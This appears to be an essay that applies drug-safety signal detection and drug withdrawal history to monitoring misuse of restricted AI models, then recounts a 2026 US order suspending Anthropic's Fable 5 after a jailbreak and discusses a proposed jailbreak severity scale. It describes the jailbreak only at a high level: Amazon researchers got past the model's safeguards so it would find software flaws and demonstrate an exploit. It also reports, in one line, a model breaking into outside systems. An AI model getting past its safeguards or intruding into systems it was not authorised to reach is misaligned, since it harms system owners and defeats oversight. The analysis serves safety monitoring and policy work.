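An IC of 0 means that reports match expectation, and each additional point means a doubling. In the example, the restricted model has 400 of the 6,400 reports, so it would be expected to have the same share of the 42 theft reports, which is about 2.6. It has 12, which makes the ratio 4.6 and the IC 2.2. (The ratio is lower than the PRR because the restricted model's own reports now count towards the expectation.)

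A simple way to shrink the IC is to add a half to both the observed and expected counts. The theft cluster's IC falls only from 2.2 to 2.0. The single report's ratio drops from 50 to 2.9, while the ratio for the fifty reports drops only to 34. Analysts usually also require the lower end of the IC's 95% range to be above zero, which is impossible with a single report.

The FDA has used a more elaborate version, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). The software first estimates how ratios are spread across the whole database, then pulls each one towards the typical value. Analysts commonly flag a pair if the lower end of its 90% range is at least 2. This works well with millions of reports on thousands of drugs, but a new AI database would have too few pairs to estimate the typical value well, so the simpler IC is probably the better choice at first.

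Shrinkage can make a real signal look ordinary. That is acceptable for reports of stolen passwords, because more will follow if the problem is real. It would be foolish to accept that risk for a report that a model had helped someone make a pathogen. A person should read such a report the same day, whatever the ratio.

### How unrelated complaints can hide a signal

Suppose users of the restricted model then send in 2,000 complaints about wrongly blocked requests, as many users of Fable 5 might have done. The model now has 2,400 reports, and theft's share falls from 3% to 0.5%, the same as for other models. The PRR falls from 6 to 1 and the signal disappears, although the twelve theft reports are still in the database.

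Drug-safety analysts call this masking. The reverse can also happen. If the developer improves its classifier and next month's complaints fall by 85%, to 300, while theft reports stay at twelve, those reports would be 12 out of 700. The PRR would then be 3.4, high enough for the screen to flag. The developer might blame the new classifier for an increase in theft that had not happened.

Reports about other companies' models can also hide a signal. If a rival receives 300 additional theft reports in a month, theft's share of the comparison row rises to 5.2%, and the restricted model's PRR falls below 1.

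The usual remedy for masking is to repeat the analysis without the reports that may be causing it. Here that means removing complaints about blocking from both rows, since removing them from only one would create a new distortion. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug accounted for 51% of the comparison pool. The paper notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects events that people rarely report. Masking should be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for drugs, because an AI database would be small, a few popular chatbots would dominate it, and the worst misuse would be among its rarest entries.

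### Why these ratios are not risks

The table doesn't show how much each model was used, so a PRR of 6 doesn't mean the restricted model is six times as dangerous. If the restricted model had been used for a million sessions and the others for a million in total, the restricted model would have 12 theft reports per million sessions and the others 30, so its reported rate would be less than half of theirs. If the others had instead been used for 100 million sessions, the restricted model's reported rate would be 40 times as high as theirs, and the PRR would still be 6.

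Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of drugs, and cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for cause and effect. They also warn that the lack of a signal does not show that a drug is safe. AI companies would be tempted to announce that their models had lower ratios than their competitors' models.

A high ratio can also reflect who uses a product. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports of pancreatitis will cluster around diabetes drugs even if the drugs don't cause it. Similarly, a model reserved for security teams will attract reports about stolen passwords because those teams investigate them.

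One way to correct for this is to compare the model only with others used for security work, but that can hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that harms the heart. The signal may appear when the drug is compared with all other drugs but disappear when it is compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of those also harm the heart. Similarly, if every model used for security work makes theft easier, each will look normal when compared with the others. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend comparing against the whole database first and using narrower comparisons as a check.

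After that, somebody has to read the reports. The twelve thefts might be twelve separate crimes, or one phishing campaign with twelve victims. In some, the attacker may never have used the model. vigiRank, a scoring system tested on the World Health Organization's database, automates a little of this judgement. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, explain that its score depends on how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, whether they include a written account, and whether there are disproportionately many of them. In an earlier test on past data, it seemed to work better than disproportionality alone. An AI version could give extra weight to reports with session logs attached, or to similar reports from unconnected organisations.

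### How often signals lead anywhere

Most drug-safety signals don't lead to a change. Citeline, a trade publisher, reported on a study of the EU drug-safety committee's first six years, in which regulators assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes. Even if every recommendation came from a different signal, fewer than one signal in 57 led to one. Screening also turns up side effects that are already on the label, so the other signals weren't all wrong. But an AI developer that restricted access at every statistical flag would be restricting it constantly.

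Informal complaints can be screened in the same way. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* compared signals from patients' posts with those in the World Health Organization's database for 422 drug-reaction pairs. Depending on the statistical rule, between 29% and 51% of the official signals also appeared in the forums, and between 51% and 75% of the forum signals were also official. With the usual PRR rule, the figures were 32% and 68%. These figures measure agreement between two imperfect sources, so they don't show how many of the signals were true. They do suggest that an AI developer could find some problems by reading public complaints but would miss most of them if it did nothing else.

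### Rofecoxib and harms that are already common

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which were already common among the older people who took it for arthritis. The best early evidence came from a trial published in 2000 that was not designed to study the heart. People on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than people on naproxen, an older painkiller, but that could have been because naproxen protected against them. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

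Doctors' reports can badly miss this kind of harm. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, 1,000 would have a heart attack in a given year without the drug, and the drug causes another 500. If doctors report only 1 in 250 of the 1,500 heart attacks, because they rarely suspect a drug in such cases, the regulator gets six reports. If the drug instead caused 20 cases of a rare blistering disease and doctors reported half of them, the regulator would get ten. The smaller harm would produce more reports, and they would stand out more because few other drugs have reports of that disease.

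The same is true of ordinary cybercrime, such as ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up files and demand payment. A model that made these attacks 5% more common could do a great deal of damage without giving any victim a reason to suspect that a model was involved. Six months without reports is therefore almost no evidence about this kind of harm.

National crime statistics can't show on their own whether one model caused a rise in attacks. In a country with 10,000 recorded ransomware attacks a year, chance alone would move the total by about 100 in either direction, so 500 extra attacks would be easy to see if nothing else changed. But arrests, new reporting rules and the release of other AI models can each change the total by more than 500. To attribute a rise to one model, investigators would have to trace attacks to its users or run controlled experiments on how much it helps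 attackers.

### Using exposure to set an expectation

Drug regulators can do better with medical records, which list who took a drug and who fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) used past records from nine American health plans to see how soon regular checks would have caught five known drug harms. Rofecoxib was among the drugs tested. The checks found four of the five harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no false alarms for two drug-event pairs included as controls. That is a good result for medicine, but a restricted AI model may be replaced in less than 13 months.

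AI developers can measure exposure from the first day, multiply it by a typical rate of misuse to get an expected number of cases, and compare that with the number they find.

People monitoring the reports will want to check them often, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs a standard test once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is about 19% with ten checks as the data accumulate, and about 32% with fifty. Anyone who keeps checking for long enough will eventually get an alarm, even if nothing has changed.

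Sequential tests set a higher bar to allow for this. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a widely used one in 2011, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Its version for counts of rare events, which assumes that they follow a Poisson distribution, uses this statistic:

LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c* / μ)

Here *c* is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected at the usual rate. If *c* is no higher than μ, the statistic is zero. Otherwise it measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the usual rate does. The analyst decides in advance how long to monitor, then looks up the threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period, however often anyone checks. Kulldorff and Silva (2015) calculated exact thresholds in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*.

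Suppose earlier models had one confirmed case of misuse per 10,000 account-days. A developer widens access to a group that adds 20,000 account-days a month, so it expects two cases a month. It plans to monitor the group for five months and to raise an alarm only after at least three cases. The threshold is then 3.06.

| Months since widening | Cases expected | Cases needed for an alarm if the developer checks only once | Cases needed under MaxSPRT |
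|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

Being able to check at any time means it takes one to three more cases to trigger an alarm. Without the minimum of three cases, a single case in roughly the first four hours would trigger one, because almost none were expected by then. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring a few cases usually lets the test detect more real problems, and often sooner, because the threshold for later alarms can be lower. They suggest a minimum of three to six.

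Their results also show that five months without an alarm would be strong evidence that the new group's true rate of misuse is not three times the expected rate, but weak evidence that it is not 50% higher. If the true rate were three times the expected rate, there would be a 99% chance of an alarm within the five months, and it would come after a little over one month on average. The chance would be 73% if the rate were double the expected rate, and only 32% if it were 50% higher. Raising the chance of catching a 50% increase to 83% would take 25 months of monitoring at this level of use, or five months with a group five times as large.

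The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US government project that analyses health plans' records, pioneered this kind of monitoring. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes how the project began weekly tests on a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents, using data from eight plans. By 2015 the project was monitoring all new childhood vaccines this way, according to Kulldorff and Silva. An earlier trial of sequential testing on the project's past data detected a known bowel problem with a rotavirus vaccine after only 2,589 doses. Researchers in South Korea have since run monthly tests on COVID-19 vaccines, as *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes.

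### Where the expected rate comes from

This calculation depends on the expected rate, which the developer of a restricted model may have little basis for estimating. Vetted users' behavior is a poor guide to the public's, so the developer should estimate the rate for new public users from public use of an earlier model, if it tracked misuse of that model in the same way.

Even then, the expected rate will be uncertain. If the rate of one per 10,000 came from 10 cases in 100,000 account-days, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about half of that to nearly double. The developer expects four cases after two months, but the true expected number could be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.4. Ten cases are alarming if four were expected, but if 7.4 were expected, the statistic would be 0.4, far below the threshold.

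Suling and Pigeot describe a later version of the test, with its own thresholds, that accounts for this by comparing the new cases directly with the old ones, without treating the old rate as known. For ten new cases, the statistic falls from 3.2 to 2.0. With ten times as much earlier data at the same rate, it would be 3.0. Developers who want a sensitive alarm for their next model should therefore start counting misuse of the current one now.

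The way cases are found also has to stay the same. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink team learned this when it used whooping cough vaccines as a test case. The older vaccine at first seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. The team found that recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because data collection had improved. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If better monitoring raised the share of misuse it catches from 30% to 60%, the number of cases would double with no change in behaviour. If a new group of customers kept their own logs, and the developer caught only half the share of misuse that it catches among other customers, a real doubling of misuse would leave the number of cases unchanged.

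Planned comparisons can catch some of these errors. A developer could run the same test on something that wider access should not affect, such as the rate of billing disputes per account. If that test also set off an alarm, the fault would probably be in the exposure count or the way reports are collected. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for monitoring vaccines in nearly real time and found that only 75% of the studies dealt with confounding (other differences that could explain a result), mostly by adjusting the expected rate.

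*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these tests usually assume old data stay fixed once analysed. But a case can be discovered long after the month it belongs to has passed its check. Anthropic, for example, found in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. If it takes 30 days to confirm a case, the developer should also leave the most recent 30 days of use out of the exposure count, or the newest users will always look safer than they are.

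### Proposals for monitoring deployed AI

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that uses reports about an AI system to check whether a group of users suffers more than its share of harm. The test compares the group's share of reports with its share of all users, and it can be updated as each report arrives. Correcting for the number of groups tested also limits false alarms across all of them.

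Groups differ in how readily they report, so the method needs an assumption about that. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members report at most *b* times as readily as average for the same amount of harm, then:

relative risk ≥ β / *b*

In the paper's example, a group is overrepresented in reports by a factor of 1.75 and reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, so it suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. For a restricted model, the group could be the accounts admitted when access was last widened. If they made up 10% of users and sent 25% of the reports, they would be overrepresented by a factor of 2.5 (β = 2.5). Even if they reported twice as readily as everyone else, they would suffer harm at least 1.25 times as often as average.

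The researchers tried the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, and it identified groups already known to be worse off, using only a fraction of the original data. The vaccine case shows why breaking reports down by group is useful. Dai and colleagues note in their later paper on individual reporting that early discussion of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination treated it as a general problem, when the raised risk was in younger men.

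The value of *b* has to come from a source other than the reports, and it could be badly wrong for new customers. Like other systems that rely on users' reports, the method will probably work better for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a medical AI system's patients have changed since it was approved, and whether its accuracy has fallen by more than a margin set in advance. They limit the proposal to systems that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and exclude language models, because monitoring is an unsolved problem even for the simpler systems.

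The same division would be useful for a restricted model. A developer could test whether the mix of requests has changed since it widened access, for example whether a larger share now involves writing exploits. This is a quick early check because it requires only the logs, without deciding which requests were harmful. But a change in the mix may only mean that more professionals have joined.

The second test would check whether the share of misuse that the safeguards miss has risen by more than a margin the developer chose beforehand. This requires cases where the right answer is known. Dolin and colleagues identify the shortage of such cases as a central obstacle in medicine, and the shortage would be worse for misuse, because a random sample of sessions would contain almost none. The developer could plant test cases, but would need many of them. With 200 planted before access is widened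 and 200 after, a fall in the share caught from 60% to 50% would only just be distinguishable from chance.

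## How access has been withdrawn and restored, for drugs and for models

When monitoring finds convincing signs of danger, a regulator or developer may withdraw access to a drug or model. Someone then has to decide what would justify restoring it. Drug regulators have made that decision several times, based on quite different kinds of evidence. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to make it for an AI model in less than three weeks, with no agreed way to measure the danger.

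### Natalizumab and the value of a registry

The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales on February 28, 2005, after two people in a trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills. Both were also taking interferon, and one had died. The companies then re-examined a death in a Crohn's disease trial, which doctors had attributed to a brain tumour, and found that PML had caused that death too.

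Three cases were enough because PML hardly ever occurs in people whose immune systems work normally. Heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were harder to detect because they occurred among thousands with other causes.

Researchers then looked for missed cases. In a 2006 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yousry and colleagues assessed 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials for an average of about 18 months. They found no further confirmed cases and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. Patients and doctors could weigh that risk against the drug's benefit, a reduction in relapses of about two thirds in its main trial.

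The FDA let natalizumab return to the market in June 2006 on condition that every American prescriber, infusion centre and patient join a registry. Doctors had to check each patient three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that.

Infections continued, and by the end of February 2012 there had been 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients worldwide. That was 2.1 per 1,000, about twice the estimate on which the drug's return had been based. The drug stayed on sale this time, and a good reason to keep it there was that doctors could by then tell which patients were most at risk. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) combined data from ordinary use, trials and a Swedish registry, and sorted patients by three things: whether their blood showed past infection with the virus that causes PML, whether they had taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and how long they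 had been on natalizumab. The estimated risk was 11.1 per 1,000 for patients with all three risk factors, more than a hundred times the risk for patients with no sign of past infection (at most 0.09 per 1,000).

In 2019 Zhovtis Ryerson and colleagues used the American registry to compare infusion schedules among patients who had the virus. They found that patients who spaced out their infusions had a 94% lower risk of PML in the main analysis. The study did not assign schedules at random, so the true effect may be smaller, but nobody could have made the comparison without the registry.

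A developer could do something similar by recording how it vetted each account, which interface the account uses and what kind of work the account is used for, and later checking which of these predict misuse. This would require many more confirmed cases of misuse than any developer has published. And unlike a patient, who can't fake a blood test, an attacker who learns which accounts a developer considers safe can try to resemble one.

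### Alosetron and the return to a smaller group

In February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. By November 10 the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases among users: 49 of ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel, and 21 of severe constipation. Ten of these patients needed surgery and three died. The maker withdrew the drug on November 28.

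Thousands of patients wrote to the FDA in protest, and many said that nothing else had worked and that they could no longer leave the house. In June 2002 the FDA allowed the drug back on the market, reportedly the first time it had done so for a drug withdrawn over safety.

In that decision, the FDA restricted alosetron to women with severe symptoms whom other treatments hadn't helped, halved the starting dose, and required doctors to enrol and patients to sign an agreement. The decision didn't depend on finding that the drug was safer than it had seemed, because someone housebound by their symptoms can reasonably accept a risk of bowel damage that would make no sense for someone with occasional discomfort.

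The letters were good evidence that withdrawal had harmed some people but poor evidence of how many, because regulators heard from patients who missed the drug and could not hear from those it had killed. Complaints about requests that a model blocked have the same bias. Later monitoring gave better numbers. Chang, Tong and Ameen (2010) found slightly under one case of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patient-years after the drug's return, and in 2016 the FDA dropped the enrolment requirement.

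The AI equivalent is to restore an ability only for users who need it badly and have no good substitute. A security team responding to an active intrusion would qualify more easily than a hobbyist learning to hack.

### Rosiglitazone and the second reading of a trial

By 2010 the FDA had two main reasons to worry about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled 42 trials and found a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack, based on just 86 heart attacks among people on the drug and 72 in the comparison groups. In a study of 227,571 Medicare patients, people on rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths than people on a similar drug. In September 2010 the FDA limited rosiglitazone to patients who couldn't control their diabetes with anything else. On the same day the European regulator recommended suspending it.

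The best evidence in rosiglitazone's favour was RECORD, a trial with 4,447 participants that the maker had run to study the drug's effects on the heart. It had found no overall increase in heart disease and stroke. But the doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and an FDA reviewer thought staff had handled some cases in ways that favoured the drug.

The FDA told the company to pay for an independent review. Researchers at Duke University reread the records without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and decided again which patients had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of heart disease. Their result was almost the same as the original. The rate of these events on rosiglitazone was 0.95 times the rate on other drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.17. The FDA removed most of the restrictions in November 2013 and the rest two years later.

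This evidence was weaker than the decision suggests. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.13, with a range from 0.80 to 1.59, so a 43% increase was still possible. The review showed that the trial's staff had classified the events fairly, which had been in doubt, but the uncertainty due to the trial's limited size remained. In 2020 Wallach and colleagues analysed patient-level data from 33 trials and again found a raised risk, this time for a combination of heart problems that included heart failure. Rosiglitazone never returned to the European market, and hardly anyone in the US was still taking it when the restrictions ended.

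An independent team could re-examine an AI developer's tests in the same way. If the developer keeps the transcripts of its attacks on its own safeguards, the team can grade them again without knowing which version of the model produced each one. This would show whether the developer had graded the results too leniently, but not whether its testers had tried hard enough to break the safeguards.

### Clozapine and the harm done by a restriction

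Clozapine helps many people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have failed, but it can wipe out the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died of this in 1975. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, and pharmacists could not supply the drug without a recent result.

Alvir and colleagues (1993) studied the records of the first 11,555 American patients and found 73 cases of the blood disorder and two deaths. The risk was highest in the first three months of treatment, when 61 of the cases appeared. The FDA later let patients who had been on the drug for longer have fewer tests, but they still had to be tested for as long as they took it.

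Meanwhile the programme was keeping people from their medicine, because a late laboratory result or a clerical error could interrupt the supply. Patients who stop clozapine suddenly can relapse badly. When a new version of the registry opened in November 2021, it caused so much trouble that the FDA told pharmacists they could dispense without the registry's authorisation. Three years later the agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary. The FDA stopped enforcing it in February 2025 and formally ended it in June.

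Few patients had died, but the advisers had to consider whether that was because the programme worked. The FDA responded by continuing to recommend the blood tests but removing the rule that required a result on file before each supply. An AI developer could similarly stop requiring approval before people use an ability, while still logging and reviewing what they do with it.

It also took 32 years after Alvir's figures for the programme to end. The makers of natalizumab and alosetron withdrew them within months of the first bad reports, but nobody faced similar pressure to drop a restriction that was slowly doing harm.

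### The order of June 12

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government stopped it. The main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
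| June 26 | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The jailbreak was the one Amazon's researchers had used to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and demonstrate an exploit. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's leading models, not only Anthropic's.

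The two sides describe the next day differently. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes, with no earlier warning, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a White House official's remark to Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, still advising the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. In both accounts, Anthropic did not think the jailbreak was serious.

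At 5:21 that afternoon Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own staff, use either model in the US or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

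### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in the letter that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models would make possible. The essay also argues that he may have lacked the authority, since someone who prompts a model receives its answer, not the model itself.

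Officials seem to have had other worries too. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had already gained access, though Semafor couldn't establish how the White House knew. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Anthropic told Semafor officials had never raised this with the company. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that trust had broken down earlier over the list of organisations with access to Mythos. Officials had approved 111, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

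The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being the whole reason for it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and that Kessler said no such review was required. In its account of the hearing, he gave no findings from the evaluation.

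If the government had real evidence that a hostile intelligence service was using the model, it was right to act within hours and may have had good reason to keep that evidence secret. If it had only the Amazon report, it acted because a safeguard had failed, with nobody known to have been harmed. Natalizumab's makers suspended sales after very few cases, but one of those patients had died.

### Anthropic's objection and the tests on weaker models

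Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if every finding of this kind led to a recall, no company could release a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

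The argument about recalls is strong. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks, so the discovery of a narrow one was not new information about the model. Officials saw the warning as an admission. One told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to *They screwed us* (2026). But the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand, and Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. If officials wanted safeguards that nobody could break, they should have demanded them before that approval, though no company knows how to build them.

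Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested its claim about other models by giving them the tasks from the Amazon report, which in effect measured the jailbreak's marginal risk. Many weaker models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic names, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of an exploit.

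Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had helped negotiate international export rules, read the research after Anthropic sent it to her. She concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. More than 80 security executives and specialists asked the government to lift the controls.

These tests show convincingly what the researchers obtained, but less convincingly what someone else could have obtained by the same route. The flaws in the report were easy, so weaker models would be expected to find them. The concern was that the bypass would also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To rule that out, a tester would have to try the bypass on hard flaws that the weaker models had missed. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it published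 no test of this kind.

Anthropic also reported no search for earlier uses of the bypass, either in its statement of June 12 or in its account of June 30. Before natalizumab returned to the market, researchers examined thousands of people who had already taken it. Under its rule of keeping data for 30 days, Anthropic should have had records of most of Fable 5's three days in public, and it could have searched them for anyone else using the same bypass. A search that found nobody would have been useful evidence, particularly given the suspicions about China.

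### The return

Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that is only weak evidence about how it would handle the next technique. It also produced more false positives, and for a while some routine coding and debugging requests went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led to the shutdown, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

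Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it. The list included over 100 US companies and agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks", the danger of the model reaching the wrong people, and found appropriate safeguards in place. He also kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

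Mythos 5 has fewer blocks than Fable 5, so a classifier built for Fable 5 can't explain why Mythos 5 returned sooner. Its return must have relied mainly on knowing who the users were, much as alosetron returned first to a narrow group of patients. Fable 5 returned to unvetted users, so its return depended far more on its safeguards.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the same risks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear what had changed officials' minds. It may have been the classifier, the tests on weaker models, or what Anthropic promised in return, including earlier government access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Those promises might reduce the risk from later models, but they weren't evidence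 about the risk from this one. Because the government never separated these reasons, the next developer whose model it withdraws won't know which evidence or promises to offer.

Two months later, Anthropic opened vulnerability searches in source code to everyone with Fable 5.1. The company was then openly offering something close to most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

### A scale for jailbreaks

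Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. The draft five-level scale that Anthropic published in early July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, was meant to supply one. Anthropic was developing it with its Glasswing partners. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Speeds up even expert attackers, with severe consequences |
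| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

The rater adds the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 whatever its other scores would have been. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is a 4, and a harmless example of a common database attack, taken from tutorials, is a 0.

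Raters may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. They may not lower it, but a company could still get a lower level by scoring the axes leniently.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a rating can change over time. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model and used it to find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did exactly the same today, the gain and the level would both be zero, because the baseline has changed and every scanner now detects the flaw.

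A rating therefore needs a date, and someone has to redo it when better public tools appear. A falling rating isn't evidence of better safeguards, because a developer's worst known jailbreak could drop from 3 to 0 without the developer fixing anything.

### Whether the scale could trigger a withdrawal

The Amazon report rates level 0 on the scale because the capability gain is zero: every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, and many could find the same flaws. If both sides had agreed beforehand to use the scale and had accepted those tests, Fable 5 would have stayed online. But officials could have objected that Anthropic ran the tests itself, and that they were concerned about the bypass itself, not one set of results from it. To address the second objection, raters would have to try each technique on hard targets and score the worst result.

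The scale is also badly suited to the threat in Lutnick's letter. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores 0 for discoverability, which is sensible if the worry is that thousands of criminals will find and use it. But a foreign intelligence service can spend months on a jailbreak and has every reason to keep it secret. Raters could use their discretion to raise the level in such a case, but they are not required to.

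None of the four axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the same weakness in CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its scale. It cites research that found that picking which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a method that takes into account whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. Similarly, a level 2 jailbreak that criminals are using against hospitals deserves a faster response than a level 3 that a trusted researcher reported in confidence. Anthropic partly allows for this. It has promised to start work immediately on a fix for the most severe class of jailbreak, and its example of that class is one that attackers are already using against power grids or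 banks.

Resilient Cyber adds that the danger depends on where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters much less in a shop's customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems.

Even a correct level 4 rating wouldn't show that withdrawing the model was the right response. A developer may be able to send a whole category of requests to a weaker model within hours and leave everything else running. The June order took Fable 5 away from people using it for contracts and chemistry homework, although the reported problem concerned software flaws. Withdrawing the whole model makes sense when a jailbreak is severe and no narrower block would hold until it is fixed.

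The scale would be most useful for preventing unnecessary withdrawals. If outsiders confirm that a jailbreak adds nothing to what public tools can do, there is little reason to take a model away from everyone. For this to work, both governments and rival companies have to trust the people who assign the scores. Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent standards group own the scale than the companies whose models it rates. So far, the industry has done the work itself. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by leading AI companies, had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS.

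### What withdrawal cannot undo

A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the order and restored it after 19 days, whereas the drug natalizumab was off the market for 15 months. This speed makes it easier to justify withdrawing a model on weak evidence, since a mistaken withdrawal removes access for weeks rather than years. However, switching off a model only prevents new use of it.

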